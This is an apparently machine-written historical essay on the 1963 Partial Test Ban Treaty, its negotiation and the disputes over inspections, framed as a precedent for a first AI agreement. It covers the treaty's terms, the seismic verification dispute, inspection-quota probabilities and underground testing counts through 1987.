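# The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: did it advance or stall later arms control, and what does it suggest for a first AI agreement?

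## What the treaty banned and the two verdicts on it

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. American writers often call it the Limited Test Ban Treaty. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes it as the first agreement negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between Washington and Moscow.

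The partial ban allowed underground tests, which continued for three more decades. A treaty banning tests in every environment, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), came only in 1996. It has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

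Historians and former officials broadly agree that the partial ban cut radioactive pollution, but they disagree about its effect on later arms control. Some hold that it opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and the nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament talks. Others hold that it calmed the public, moved testing out of sight and delayed a total ban by decades. The dispute bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because a first AI agreement between rival governments would probably be narrow too, and its designers would want to know whether a narrow start helps or hinders later agreements.

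### Tests, yield and fallout

A nuclear test is a trial explosion that shows weapon designers whether a device works and how powerful it is. Its yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

In an atmospheric test, the device explodes in the open air. If it is close to the surface, the fireball sucks up soil, coral or water, and radioactive products of the explosion stick to this material. The radioactive material that comes back down is called fallout. The heavier particles land downwind within hours, while the finest can stay in the upper atmosphere for months and come down almost anywhere. For an underground test, a crew seals the device in a deep shaft or tunnel. If the seal holds, the rock keeps in nearly all the radioactivity.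 Distant instruments can still record the shock wave, but it may look like a small earthquake. In 1963, other countries could therefore detect an atmospheric test much more easily than a small underground one.

Testing became a world issue in March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Department of State's official history of the negotiations, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the expected yield was 8 megatons and the actual yield about 15. The actual yield was roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Dangerous fallout spread far beyond the area planners had estimated, causing radiation sickness among the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, places the fishermen 85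 miles from the test site and writes that the 1954 test series spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of ocean. Radioactive rain from a Soviet hydrogen bomb test also fell on Japan.

These accidents injured people whose country had no nuclear weapons and no say in the tests. That same year, India made the first proposal for an agreement to ban testing, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*. Over the following years, the UN General Assembly passed about a dozen resolutions on the subject.

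Fallout was also found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, according to the JFK Library. The substance that caused most alarm was strontium-90, which behaves chemically much like calcium. Cows take it in with grass and pass it on in their milk, and a growing child's body builds it into bones and teeth, where it gives off radiation for decades. Researchers in the Baby Tooth Survey collected children's baby teeth to measure it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2017) reports that they found a marked increase in strontium-90 among children born after large-scale testing began.

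The number of people the tests would harm was debatable. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy (1963) conceded that the number of cancers might seem statistically small compared with natural hazards. But he argued that the tests were not a natural hazard and that they polluted other nations' air "without their knowledge and without their consent."

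### The terms

The treaty, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has a preamble and five short articles. Each party promises in Article I not to carry out any nuclear weapon test, or any "other nuclear explosion", in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and not to help anyone else do so. The phrase "other nuclear explosion" covers civil uses such as digging canals. American officials explained that, without additional controls, nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test.

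The treaty's only restriction on underground explosions is that they must not cause radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that conducts them. It does not limit their number, yield or purpose, so a government could go on developing warheads by testing underground.

The treaty does not provide for inspections. Talks on a total ban had broken down over on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious event to find out whether it was a nuclear test. The partial ban avoided the problem by covering only the tests that each side believed it could detect with its own instruments. Kennedy told Americans that it required "no control posts, no onsite inspection, no international body." He admitted that a test millions of miles out in space might go undetected, but he thought the risk was small because a state could do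 the same work more easily, and legally, underground.

The treaty is of unlimited duration, but any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Each government judges for itself whether that has happened. Amending the treaty is much harder than leaving it, because each of the three original parties has a veto.

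The treaty mentions a total ban twice. In the preamble, the three governments say they seek an end to all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and are "determined to continue negotiations to this end." Article I adds that allowing underground tests does not rule out a later treaty banning them too. The parties therefore had not formally settled for a partial ban. But the treaty set no deadline or forum for the talks and no consequence if they failed, and much of the later argument is about how much such a promise mattered.

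Kennedy himself said the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of nuclear weapons or restrict their use in war.

### Who signed and who refused

The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. Any state could join, and more than a hundred had signed by the following spring. About 125 states are parties today, and NTI notes that the treaty still binds those that remain outside the CTBT.

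France and China refused to sign the treaty. France had carried out its first test in 1960, and its government had maintained that it would keep testing until there was agreement on nuclear disarmament, including an end to weapons production and a ban on possession. China had not yet tested a weapon, and its experts' advice to Premier Zhou Enlai implied that the treaty protected a monopoly. They told him that the three signatories had already run enough atmospheric tests that the ban would do little to limit them, and that these countries could keep enlarging their arsenals by testing underground.

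In making his case for the treaty, Kennedy assured Americans that the country would keep all the nuclear strength it needed, which gives that argument some support. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Even so, the treaty achieved its main purpose. Kimball and Boese credit it with significantly reducing atmospheric fallout, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that radiation levels downwind of the American test sites began to approach natural levels. Critics of the treaty generally accept this but object to its other effects.

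### The stepping-stone reading and the ceiling reading

The stepping-stone reading is that the partial ban made later agreements more likely or brought them about sooner. Kennedy gave this reading its best-known phrase in his address of 26 July 1963, when he called the treaty "an important first step". The heads of the three delegations used the same words in their Moscow communiqué, which the American Presidency Project reproduces. Kennedy also said the treaty could be "the opening wedge" in a campaign to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries.

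The president making these forecasts needed two-thirds of the Senate to vote for the treaty, and he hedged them, saying that no one could predict what further agreements, "if any," would follow. Later judgments carry more weight. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, reviewed about a dozen treaties negotiated in twelve years. He singled out the partial ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses for introducing the two leading nuclear powers to "the practice of verified restraint." This suggests a possible way for one agreement to lead to another, since governments could learn from a modest treaty that they can limit themselves, check on each other and be no worse off.

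Other evidence that the treaty advanced later arms control is weaker than it looks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the 1963 treaty laid the groundwork for the CTBT, but its explanation relies largely on better instruments for detecting underground explosions, which scientists might well have developed anyway. Bill Clinton signed the CTBT in 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the partial ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. This shows that Clinton wanted to present the two treaties as one story, but it isn't evidence that the first led to the second.

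The ceiling reading is that the partial ban made a total ban less likely or later than it would otherwise have been. Boyer quotes Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster." Boyer cites the remark in a passage on weapons and tests, which describes both powers taking advantage of the treaty's "gaping loophole" to develop sophisticated techniques of underground testing. Doty, writing in the same year as Feld about the same twelve years, was looking at treaties and the habits they formed.

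Two mechanisms could produce a ceiling. One is displacement, the movement of a restricted activity into a form or place that the agreement leaves free, as when testing moved underground. Displacement shows that the partial ban failed to stop weapons development, but it doesn't by itself establish the ceiling reading, which is that the partial ban delayed a total ban. To support that reading, a critic must also show, for example, that laboratories and armed forces came to depend on underground tests and then fought to keep them.

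The other mechanism is pressure release, in which a partial agreement reduces public or diplomatic demand for further limits. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty's success "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a total ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* similarly says that the treaty helped persuade many activists that the nuclear crisis was over. It also cites exhaustion and the general easing of Soviet-American relations, so the treaty was at most one of several causes.

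Kimball and Boese endorse part of both readings, since they also describe the treaty as a precedent for later disarmament agreements. The readings are claims about causes, and both can be true because a single treaty can help one later agreement and hinder another. The partial ban might have made the NPT easier to negotiate, by showing that the superpowers could agree on something, while also reducing support for a campaign against testing that had relied on fear of fallout. The readings conflict only over the total ban. The treaty may have both helped and hindered it, and the question is which effect was stronger. Both effects may also have been weak. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted calmer relations, and that wish could have produced the partial ban and the later agreements without one leading to the other.

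### Three checks

Three checks help to separate these possibilities, and they apply to each episode from 1963 onward as well as to the later comparisons.

A change caused by the treaty must come after it and be more than the continuation of something already under way. China tested its first bomb a year after the treaty, but its program dated from the 1950s, so the sequence alone is not evidence of the treaty's influence. Public opinion was also shifting before the treaty. Boyer reports that in late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium then in force (a halt to testing by declaration, without a treaty). By July 1961, the public favored testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll that the JFK Library cites. Because opinion could evidently swing this far without a treaty, a fall in concern after 1963 is weaker evidence that the treaty relieved public pressure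 than it would be if concern had been steady before.

A claim that the treaty advanced or stalled later arms control should be backed by some record of how it did so. Good evidence would be a negotiator who reused its wording, a government that cited it as a reason to accept or refuse the next step, or a campaign group whose members left because they thought the job was done. A verdict delivered years later, even by someone as well placed as Feld or Doty, is weaker evidence because it may only assume that the treaty caused what followed it.

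**The likely course of events without the treaty.** This is the hardest check, and much depends on choosing the right comparison. Comparing the partial ban with a total ban is fair only if a total ban was within reach in 1963, which has to be judged from the record of the negotiations. If it was not, the realistic alternative was probably more testing in the open air, perhaps interrupted by another moratorium. The ceiling reading, that the partial ban delayed a total one, would then be right only if continued fallout would have kept the public angry enough, for long enough, to force a total ban before 1996. That is conceivable, but it would also have meant years of additional strontium-90 in children's teeth. A critic who could prove the delay would still have to show that an earlier total ban was worth that contamination.

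## How talks on a total ban ended in a partial one, 1958 to 1963

The three governments that signed the partial ban had spent most of the previous five years negotiating a total one. Their talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and repeatedly stalled over small underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit a share of the sites where the cause was unclear, but the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies. If the negotiators could have settled that dispute, the partial ban may have prevented a total one. Otherwise, the argument that the treaty stalled later arms control has to rest on what happened after 1963.

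### The experts' conference

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick." He proposed that scientists first meet to work out whether anyone could police a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that ending tests was a political decision, but a month later he agreed to the meeting.

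The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and had very little evidence to work with. Richards and Zavales (1996) note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that only one underground nuclear test had taken place by then, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada the previous September.

The delegates relied on one method to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground under every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground under some stations first moves down. The experts wanted a clear reading from at least five stations. Smaller events give weaker signals, so identifying smaller tests required more stations.

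American scientists calculated that it would take about 650 posts around the world to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and a less demanding target of five kilotons, and both sides accepted a system close to his proposal. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, gives the agreed number of posts as 170. The experts expected this network to pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more.

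The instruments could not classify about one event in ten, and a government that had tested a weapon could call it an earthquake. Soviet scientists expected about 20 such events a year and American scientists about 100. The experts recommended inspecting the sites of these events. In his account of the conference, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, Scoville reasoned that no violator could feel safe if inspectors visited these sites and those of a random selection of smaller events.

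The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every unidentified event inspected on site, while Soviet delegates wanted an international commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each government.

### The moratorium and the disputed earthquakes

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from the start of formal talks. All three governments hurried through a last series of tests in September and October, then stopped. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between rival powers, classes the moratorium as a success that turned into a failure. The moratorium held for nearly three years, but uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion hampered the talks.

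The uncertainty grew almost at once. In January 1959, the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new underground tests in Nevada had undermined the experts' findings. He said the agreed system would identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then told Congress that the Soviet Union and China probably had between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion.

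Romney's estimate was far too high. Richards and Zavales report that the true number was approximately zero, though this became apparent only in the early 1970s. According to Burr and Montford, Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and the secrecy of their work kept anyone from finding the error for several years. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the figures at the time.

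Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a huge cavity, which in theory could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A ten-kiloton test would have required a cavity of about a million cubic meters, and one government panel thought a tenfold reduction in the signal was more realistic. Still, the theory survived scrutiny. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it.

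Exempting underground tests now looked like a way forward, and some of the first people to suggest it wanted to keep testing. In September 1958, Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had sought an exemption for small underground tests. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, proposed in January 1959 to ban only atmospheric tests until the verification problem was solved. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that such an offer would let the Soviets break off the talks and put all the blame on Washington. But in April, Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban covering the oceans and the atmosphere up to 50 kilometers. Khrushchev rejected it, saying the Americans would go on testing underground and in space.

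This history gives the ceiling reading some support, since part of the American weapons establishment found a partial ban attractive precisely because it protected underground testing.

### The near-agreement of 1960

Khrushchev was more flexible about inspections. In May 1959, he wrote to Eisenhower that if the governments fixed a yearly number of visits in advance, the control commission would not have to vote on each one, which opened a way around the veto. He named no figure but said "no large number would be necessary." From then on, the two sides bargained over the number.

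On 11 February 1960, the United States proposed to ban atmospheric and underwater tests, along with any underground test that registered 4.75 or more on the seismic magnitude scale. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to an explosion of about 20 kilotons. Smaller underground tests would remain legal while the three countries did joint research on detecting them. On 19 March, the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that all three also suspended the smaller tests. Against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, Eisenhower agreed to suspend them for a year, leaving his successor to decide whether to continue.

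The two large questions left were how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. Khrushchev would discuss the number of inspections only with the other heads of government, at a summit due to open in Paris in May. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who joined that agency's test-ban staff the following year, writes that the three governments had come close to an agreement and that the U-2 incident ended any remaining chance of one under Eisenhower.

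The summit would still have had a lot to settle. The Soviet negotiators did not propose a number of inspections until July, when they offered three a year, while the Western proposal was 20. The two sides also disagreed about how many control posts to build in the Soviet Union. The Soviets wanted no inspections during the first phase of construction, which would probably have taken four years.

The agreement nearly reached in 1960 was also a partial ban. It combined a treaty banning tests above a threshold with a temporary halt to smaller tests. Even so, it would have been much stricter than the 1963 treaty, which put no limit on the size of underground tests. Richards and Zavales note that the threshold, a seismic magnitude of 4.75, corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. It would therefore have restricted Soviet testing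 far more than either government realized.

### The return to testing

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 and continued the talks, offering to accept as few as 12 inspections. Both governments were under pressure from their armed forces to resume testing, and a crisis over the status of West Berlin increased that pressure. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of nuclear tests that it had evidently been preparing for some time.

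Two days later, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that would not require inspectors. Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of at least 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded.

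The Soviet Union broke no treaty by resuming tests, and Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to do the same. But the Soviet resumption made Washington unwilling to rely on a halt without verification. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe, who favored a test ban, concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for their new series during the moratorium. In November 1961, Moscow proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, together with a moratorium on underground tests while the parties worked out a control system. The United States and Britain rejected the proposal because it did not provide for inspection.

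### Three inspections or seven

By 1962, better seismic research had lowered the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for underground tests and so require inspection. Project Vela, an American research program, found that year that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100 as previously estimated. Above magnitude 4.0, the estimate fell from 600 to 170.

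Encouraged by this, the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties on 27 August 1962. One would have banned all tests, with no threshold, and left the number of inspections open. The other was a partial ban that required no inspectors. The Soviet government rejected the total ban because of the inspections and the partial ban because it allowed underground tests. Bechhoefer's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (1973) notes that the West had suggested a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and that the Soviet government had refused each time.

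After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He claimed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would settle for two to four. Dean denied it, and the interpreter supported him. The United States was then asking for eight to ten inspections and soon lowered that to seven. Kennedy had privately authorized William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, to settle for five.

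Goodby took part in the talks that followed in January 1963 and described them in an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy. The Americans wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do before discussing the number of visits. If inspectors could work freely, Goodby's colleagues thought they might persuade the Senate to accept as few as five visits, though most doubted it would accept only three. The Soviet delegates would not discuss the procedures or accept more than three visits. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one."

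### What a quota could catch

The American figure of 20 inspections a year began as a sampling rule. In 1960, officials agreed to ask for inspections of 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union. They expected this to come to about 20 inspections a year, which implies about 100 unidentified events. Richards and Zavales give the proportion as 30 percent, which would imply about 67.

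Suppose one of the unidentified events is a hidden test and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. The chance that they visit the test is the quota divided by the number of events. With 100 events, a quota of three gives a 3 percent chance, seven gives 7 percent and 20 gives 20 percent.

A country developing a weapon would probably need several tests, which would improve the inspectors' chances. If *k* of the *N* events are tests and inspectors visit *q* of them, the chance of visiting at least one test is 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *q*) / C(*N*, *q*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five tests among 100 events, the chances rise to 14, 31 and 68 percent.

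Better seismology changes these results because it reduces the number of events that inspectors have to choose from. By August 1962, Vela data suggested that only 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. More remained unidentified when smaller events were included. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (F.A.S. Newsletter, 1963), a report on congressional hearings that March, says that of about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0, instruments could definitely identify 20 and would give some evidence that another 75 were earthquakes, which left 75 unidentified. The table applies the formula to these estimates. Each cell gives the chance of visiting a single hidden test, followed by the chance of visiting at least one of five.

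| Unidentified events a year | Quota of 3 | Quota of 7 | Quota of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (above magnitude 4.75, as assumed in 1960) | 3%; 14% | 7%; 31% | 20%; 68% |
| 15 (above magnitude 4.75, data of 1962) | 20%; 74% | 47%; 98% | 100%; 100% |
| 75 (above magnitude 4.0, data of 1963) | 4%; 19% | 9%; 40% | 27%; 80% |

By the standard Washington had set in 1960, Khrushchev's three inspections had become enough for a treaty with a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.75. With 15 unidentified events, three inspections offered the same 20 percent chance of finding a single test as 20 inspections had offered with 100 events. But the Western draft of 1962 had dropped the threshold. A total ban also had to cover smaller explosions, and three inspections offered about a 4 percent chance of finding one of those.

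*Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 Harvard Crimson editorial, argued that the difference between three and seven inspections could have no "qualitative significance" for either country. This is fair for a single small test, which inspectors would probably have missed under either quota. But with a series of five such tests, seven inspections instead of three would have roughly doubled the chance of detection, from 19 to 40 percent.

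The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favor the inspectors. They would have chosen sites using evidence, such as intelligence reports that could point to suspicious events, rather than at random. An event in a very remote place or under deep water was also less likely to be a test. The American request for seven inspections relied on this kind of information.

The table omits other factors that would have helped a cheater. A deep explosion leaves its radioactive debris in a small volume of rock, so inspectors would have had to look for signs such as recently used mine shafts. To prove a violation, Scoville wrote, they might have had to drill many hundreds of feet. If they recognized only half the tests whose sites they visited, every single-test figure in the table would fall by half. They might also have gone to the wrong place. In December 1961, the United States exploded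 a three-kiloton device about 350 meters down in New Mexico, and seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometers, a depth that would have marked it as an earthquake. A test muffled in a cavity might not have registered at all.

It is also unclear how high the risk of exposure must be to deter cheating. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, reported in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence." Many senators wanted much more certainty.

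### The obstacles

Khrushchev had some reason to fear inspectors. Eisenhower and his advisers had privately discussed the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and Soviet security had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who gave the West important information about Soviet strategic forces. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A higher quota of inspections would have increased the risk of exposing that weakness, however well it was designed to catch cheating.

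The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had objections that no inspection quota could have met. Goodby recounts that in April 1963 they opposed any treaty without a threshold below which the United States could legally test. They also told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that American nuclear superiority depended on an energetic test program "in all environments." McNamara thought the country would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one.

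Scientists at the weapons laboratories had great influence on the argument about cheating, although the laboratories could not veto a treaty. Teller warned Republican members of Congress in January 1963 that accepting the Soviet proposals would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. But the scientists did not all agree, and in 1958 Carson Mark of Los Alamos had disputed Teller's claims about concealing underground tests.

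These doubts mattered most in the Senate. Senator Thomas Dodd, in a letter that the F.A.S. Newsletter reprinted, argued that five years of concessions had turned the inspection system into a "hollow shell." Richards and Zavales conclude that a total ban probably lacked enough support in Congress even if the Soviets had agreed on the number of inspections. The Senate approved the partial ban by a large majority, but it did so after the administration had promised the Joint Chiefs that underground testing would continue, so the vote doesn't show that a total ban would have passed.

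The hardest obstacle was getting both Khrushchev and the Senate to agree. A lower quota of on-site inspections made a treaty more acceptable to him but less acceptable to the senators, and perhaps no number would have satisfied both.

### Ten days in Moscow

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without insisting on a moratorium on underground tests. Relief after the Cuban crisis and the growing split between the Soviet Union and China probably both contributed to his change of mind.

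The American and British envoys, W. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July. Harriman had instructions to seek a total ban and to accept a partial one if necessary. When the envoys raised a total ban, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of inspections. They suggested safeguards against spying, and he compared their assurances to a cat's promise not to eat mice. The American delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their seismologists were all out of Moscow or otherwise unavailable.

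The negotiators spent the rest of the talks on a draft treaty that Goodby and a colleague had largely written the year before. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. They wanted the withdrawal clause to mention nuclear explosions, so that a Chinese test would clearly be a reason to leave. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko objected, and the two sides settled on the vaguer "extraordinary events." Gromyko pressed for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Western envoys agreed only to mention the subject in the communiqué. The negotiators initialed the treaty on 25 July, ten days after their first meeting.

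### Was a total ban possible?

People who think a total ban was narrowly missed can point to the spring of 1960 and to the mistakes in the seismic estimates. If American officials had known in 1959 how few earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions, they would have had much less reason to reopen the experts' findings. The proposed network would also have performed far better than they expected. Richards and Zavales find that even without it, monitoring had reached by the late 1960s the standard Washington wanted in 1963. Given this, the Soviet offer of November 1961 to stop all testing without inspectors looks less reckless than it did at the time.

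But officials could not rely on methods that scientists had not yet developed, and the Soviets had just ended the moratorium with a surprise series of tests. Burr and Montford think that other disagreements would probably have prevented a treaty even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections. John Trattner, a journalist who covered the Geneva talks, overstated the case when he told ADST that the Soviets never intended to accept an effective ban. In 1958, they agreed that foreign observers could join sampling flights over their territory, and they later gave up the veto and accepted the threshold. These were large concessions for a government that only wanted to appear cooperative.

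On balance, a total ban was not available in July 1963. Khrushchev had ruled out the inspections the Senate would have required before the two sides drafted the final text of the partial ban. The best opportunity had come in 1960, but for a treaty that would have limited underground tests without permanently ending them. It is also not clear that the partial ban stopped the larger negotiation. For four years, Khrushchev rejected Western offers of a partial ban and held out for a total one, and that produced no agreement either. Having a partial ban to fall back on may have made Western leaders less willing to take political risks for a total one, but Kennedy's readiness to accept five inspections suggests that he was still trying.

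Without the treaty, the most likely alternative in the summer of 1963 was a voluntary halt to atmospheric tests, based on Kennedy's pledge of 10 June. This would have prevented much of the same fallout while it lasted, but it would have left each government free to resume testing at any time, as the Soviet Union had done two years earlier.

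## Underground testing after 1963

The treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the senators present, and Burr and Montford judge that hostile testimony from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have doomed it. That summer, the Chiefs dropped their demand for tests in every environment and agreed to support the partial ban if the government made four commitments, which became known as the safeguards. These committed Washington to extensive underground testing, which the treaty allowed but did not require.

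### The safeguards

First, the government would carry out a comprehensive and aggressive program of underground tests. Second, it would give the weapons laboratories more money. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Kennedy made these two promises to win the Chiefs' support. Third, the government would keep the facilities needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required them or the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Norris and Cochran's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (1994) reports that the United States kept Thor rockets on Johnston Island in the Pacific from 1963 to 1975 for this purpose. Fourth, the government would improve its own means of detecting violations.

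Better detection could also make a total ban easier to police. Between 1963 and the early 1970s, the United States set off seven underground nuclear explosions to learn how to detect, locate and identify such explosions.

The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, with 66 votes needed, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides. Nobody knows whether the Chiefs could have persuaded that many senators, but the administration was willing to concede a good deal to avoid the risk.

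On 1 November 1963, three weeks after the treaty entered into force, the Atomic Energy Commission signed an agreement with the Air Force to use Pahute Mesa, a 166-square-mile area in Nevada where it would conduct its larger underground tests. The government added more land to the test site in 1964 and 1965.

Underground testing cost more than open-air testing and employed many people, including drillers, miners, engineers and guards. In fiscal year 1993, when the United States conducted no tests, the Nevada testing organization still had about 6,900 workers and a budget of about $450 million. In 1986, the government had begun work on a $98 million building for assembling test devices. Its planners envisioned two dozen or more tests a year, although the country was then conducting about 15. The building was due to open in 1995, three years after the last American test.

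Underground testing therefore had a budget, and people and firms had a stake in its continuing. Many of these groups predated the treaty. The test site's main contractor had worked there since 1952, and the weapons laboratories had been designing bombs for at least as long. The safeguards gave these groups a promise they could hold the government to. Whether they used it to block a total ban has to be judged from the later negotiations.

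### Tests by year

The annual counts in the table below come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945 - 24 Sept 1996*, and originally from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Open" covers tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American yields are estimates by Norris and Cochran. The US government published most yields only as ranges, such as "less than 20 kilotons," so the two assigned an average to each range. Their yield figures include joint tests with Britain, which the counts mostly leave out.

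| Year | US open | US underground | US yield (megatons) | Soviet open | Soviet underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 20.8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 0.3 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 35.6 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 24.1 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
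| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 1.1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0.6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 2.2 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 1.3 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 4.8 | 0 | 17 |
| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 2.9 | 0 | 19 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 3.1 | 0 | 16 |
| 1971 | 0 | 24 | 4.9 | 0 | 23 |
| 1972 | 0 | 27 | 0.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 1973 | 0 | 24 | 1.1 | 0 | 17 |
| 1974 | 0 | 22 | 0.8 | 0 | 21 |
| 1975 | 0 | 22 | 4.0 | 0 | 19 |
| 1976 | 0 | 20 | 4.5 | 0 | 21 |
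| 1977 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 24 |
| 1978 | 0 | 19 | 0.6 | 0 | 31 |
| 1979 | 0 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 | 31 |
| 1980 | 0 | 14 | 0.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 1981 | 0 | 16 | 0.4 | 0 | 21 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0.6 | 0 | 19 |
| 1983 | 0 | 18 | 0.3 | 0 | 25 |
| 1984 | 0 | 18 | 0.5 | 0 | 27 |
| 1985 | 0 | 17 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1986 | 0 | 14 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1987 | 0 | 14 | 0.4 | 0 | 23 |
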